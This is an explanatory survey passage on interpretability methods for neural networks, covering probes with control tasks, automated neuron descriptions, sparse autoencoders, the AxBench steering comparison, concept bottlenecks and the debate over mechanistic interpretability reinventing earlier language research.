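By 2016, language researchers were training probes to find grammatical information in networks. A probe may succeed because the network's activations represent grammar or because the probe has learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to distinguish these explanations. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. If "dog" was given the adverb tag, for example, every "dog" counted as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag.

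Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at the real task, but far better at memorising random tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

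Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent grammar better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have had higher accuracy because it makes individual words easier to identify.

TCAV takes a similar precaution by repeating the test with new random images, which shows whether a concept's effect on the output is consistent. A control task instead measures how much a probe could have learned without help from the property in question. It does not test whether the network uses that property.

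*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are quite unlike real language, because they give each word the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe tested, although another test had suggested the opposite. Activations usually contain information about which word they represent, so good performance on a control task may be partly due to the activations and not just the probe.

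One alternative is to measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), this requires less tuning of the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to newer questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a vector's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiment beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the chance that a positive example ranks above a negative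 one, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Neurons described by another model

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to automatically describe neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller language model. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then predicted the activations from the description alone, and the description's score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 of about 307,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

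Like CLIP-Dissect, this method has an open vocabulary. It also tests whether a description can predict what the neuron does, which is a harder test than showing people the examples that activate the neuron most.

Language models had some of the same problems as image models, where a unit's name could depend on the image collection. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, reported that neurons in the language model BERT seemed to have different meanings depending on which texts the researchers examined. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that a possible reason is that one neuron responds to several unrelated things, like the GoogLeNet unit that responded to both horses and dogs.

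### Sparse autoencoders

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It converts an activation vector $h$ into a long list of feature values $z$, then reconstructs the vector from that list:

$$z = \sigma(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

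The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of features that are not zero.

Suppose $h = (3, 4)$ and the dictionary has three features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The autoencoder can reconstruct $h$ exactly as 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. With $\lambda = 1$, the two-feature solution has a penalty of 2 and the one-feature solution has a penalty of 1, so training favours the one-feature solution.

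Nobody has named the features at this point. Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Researchers, or more often a language model, then read the texts that activate a feature and write a label for it. TCAV works in the opposite order: the user chooses a concept and then looks for its vector. This is convenient for a user who already has a concept in mind, such as stripes, but it cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to test.

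Some earlier methods also found features before naming them. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) lists work on sparse codes for language from 2018 onwards. In computer vision, ACE found candidate concepts in image segments. Another method, ICE, breaks an image network's activations into a small number of directions, which people then name from example images. The main change with SAEs was that the dictionaries and the models were larger. Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, includes dictionaries with about 16,000 and 131,000 features for a single layer, whereas Broden had labels for 1,197 concepts.

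Kůr and colleagues treat several methods of this kind as autoencoders and prove a result that would also apply to SAEs. If the network's output changes at most $L$ times as much as the activations do, replacing the activations with their reconstruction changes the output by at most $L$ times the reconstruction error. With $L = 3$ and a reconstruction error of 0.1, the output error is at most 0.3 (both errors are root mean squares). This bound limits how much information the features lose, but it does not show that their labels are right. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2026 that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, so a dictionary is not a complete list of the model's concepts.

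To steer a model with an SAE, researchers can add a feature's direction to the activations or hold the feature at a high value. In 2024 Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The direction usually comes from the decoder because the encoder's weights, though good for detecting a concept, may also cancel out unrelated signals, as in the baseball example.

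### AxBench

Wu and colleagues compared these methods under the same conditions. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, they used 500 concepts drawn from labels that language models had written for Gemma Scope's features. Another language model helped produce 144 training texts for each concept, half of them containing it. The test texts included difficult negative examples, which use a related word in a different sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, one might describe a dental bridge.

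The first task was to detect the concept in a text. In the second, the model followed ordinary instructions while each method tried to steer it towards the concept. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent text ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

A reply with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a reply that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" in every sentence scores 0 if it is unrelated to the instruction.

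| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, original label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting means asking a model in words whether the concept is present, or asking it to include the concept in a reply. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single vector for both detection and steering.

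The linear probe and the difference in means were about equally good at detecting concepts, but the difference in means was more than twice as good at steering. A classifier's normal can therefore detect a concept well and still be a poor direction for steering the model. The baseball example suggests one explanation, although AxBench did not test it. The result also matters for TCAV, because the normal of an accurate concept classifier may not be a good direction for measuring the concept's effect.

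Much of the SAEs' weakness at detection came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to choose the feature that best matched each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. They acknowledge that automatic labels often describe single words and miss more abstract properties.

A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914 on the detection task. This suggests that the task was rather easy, so a high detection score is not good evidence that a method has found an abstract concept inside the model.

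Jørgensen and Hansen think AxBench underestimated SAEs. They labeled features with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, so a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the sites they used, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored 0.615 in AxBench. Prompting was still better.

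The two studies asked somewhat different questions. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and had to choose a feature for it, even if none fitted well. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each site. One of their filters also favoured features likely to affect the output, though dropping it made little difference. Their results show that some features steer well when the label fits, but not that a typical feature does. Simpler concepts may also have helped, since prompting improved too.

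### Bottlenecks from discovered features

Researchers also brought SAEs back to image classification. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) describes a bottleneck built on an SAE trained on CLIP's image vectors. Because CLIP puts text in the same space, a program can name each feature after the word whose vector is closest to the feature's direction. The feature values form the concept layer, and a linear classifier predicts the class from them. The same named dictionary can be used for many datasets, whereas the label-free bottlenecks of Oikarinen and colleagues need a new list of concepts for each set of classes.

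*Discover-then-Name* reports that the names were mostly appropriate and the classifiers performed well, and suggests that telling very similar classes apart may take a larger dictionary. The method doesn't require concepts that the network has not learned. But high accuracy doesn't prove that the names are right, and this objection applies to a dictionary with thousands of features just as it does to a long list of phrases.

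In 2025, Chung-En Sun and colleagues, including Oikarinen and Weng, published a method for building concept bottlenecks into language models. This is the clearest case of continuity, since Oikarinen and Weng had also developed CLIP-Dissect and the label-free bottleneck. The text classifier has much the same design as the image version. It scores a text on concepts that a language model has proposed, and a linear layer predicts the class from those scores. The researchers report accuracy close to that of ordinary classifiers, and sometimes better.

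Generating text is harder, because a short list of concepts cannot determine the next word. After "The capital of France is", the concepts "geography" and "Europe" do not distinguish Paris from Rome. Sun and colleagues therefore added unnamed units next to the named ones, like the side-channel of Havasi and colleagues. Training penalises the unnamed units for carrying the same information as the named concepts, because that could make the named concepts irrelevant. A user can steer the text by raising the value of a named concept. But the unnamed units still affect every word, so the named concepts explain only part of the output.

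### Representations that a model can verbalise

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the concepts that a model's activations are "poised to verbalize". Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how activations affect the model's later output, averaged over many contexts, according to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a summary on a neuroscience blog. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how each output changes with each input. If a small change to the activations in one direction tends to make the model write "spider" later, the lens links that direction to the concept "spider".

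The calculation is closely related to TCAV's, which also uses derivatives of the output. Unlike TCAV, the Jacobian lens needs no examples of a concept, because the words in the output supply the names. Averaging over contexts can hide a direction's effect. If the direction makes "spider" more likely in half of the contexts and equally less likely in the other half, the average is zero. TCAV shares this drawback to some extent.

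Gurnee and colleagues argue that these representations work like a global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes some information available for speech and deliberate reasoning while most processing remains inaccessible. If so, a vocabulary of verbalisable concepts will leave out much of what the model computes. A concept that influences an answer without making any particular word more likely would be hard to find with such a vocabulary.

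*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) examines the comparison with the brain. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists from outside Anthropic, but they discussed the work with one of its authors while it was in progress, and the work changed partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore closer to a detailed review than to an independent replication.

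### The dispute over rediscovery

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that researchers in "mechanistic interpretability" often reinvented methods that language researchers already had. Chris Olah coined the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of image networks' internal workings from saliency maps. His group turned to language models in 2021. By then, language researchers had been studying neurons and training probes for several years, and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018.

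Many of the newcomers came from outside the field because they were worried about the risks of AI. They often published on forums that established researchers did not read, and overlooked earlier papers. For example, an influential guide credited a 2022 paper with activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes). Two other groups had already used it on neural networks in 2020. In 2023 the language researcher Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Some of the criticism also came from within AI safety research.

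Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, but they also credit the newer one with attracting people and money to the field and with discovering induction heads, pairs of components that help a model continue a repeated sequence.

Scale is the strongest argument for the newer work's originality, since nobody had examined tens of thousands of features in one layer of a large language model before. Causal tests are now more common, but Bau and colleagues were switching units on and off in image generators in 2018, and language researchers were controlling individual neurons in translation systems by 2019. Vision and language researchers had also discovered concepts without labels, though on a smaller scale.

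The complaint is mainly about neglected research on language, so it does not establish that anyone copied or ignored the work on images. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe interpretability in computer vision around 2020 as mostly saliency maps, which understates the importance of Network Dissection and TCAV. Some of the people who developed those methods later joined the newer community. Wattenberg and David Bau, for instance, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

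Whoever deserves the credit, overlooking earlier work caused practical problems. Critics of probing had been asking for better baselines since at least 2018, and Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that SAEs had inherited many of the same problems. A few months later, AxBench compared SAEs with the difference in means, which was simpler, needed less compute and did better at both tasks.
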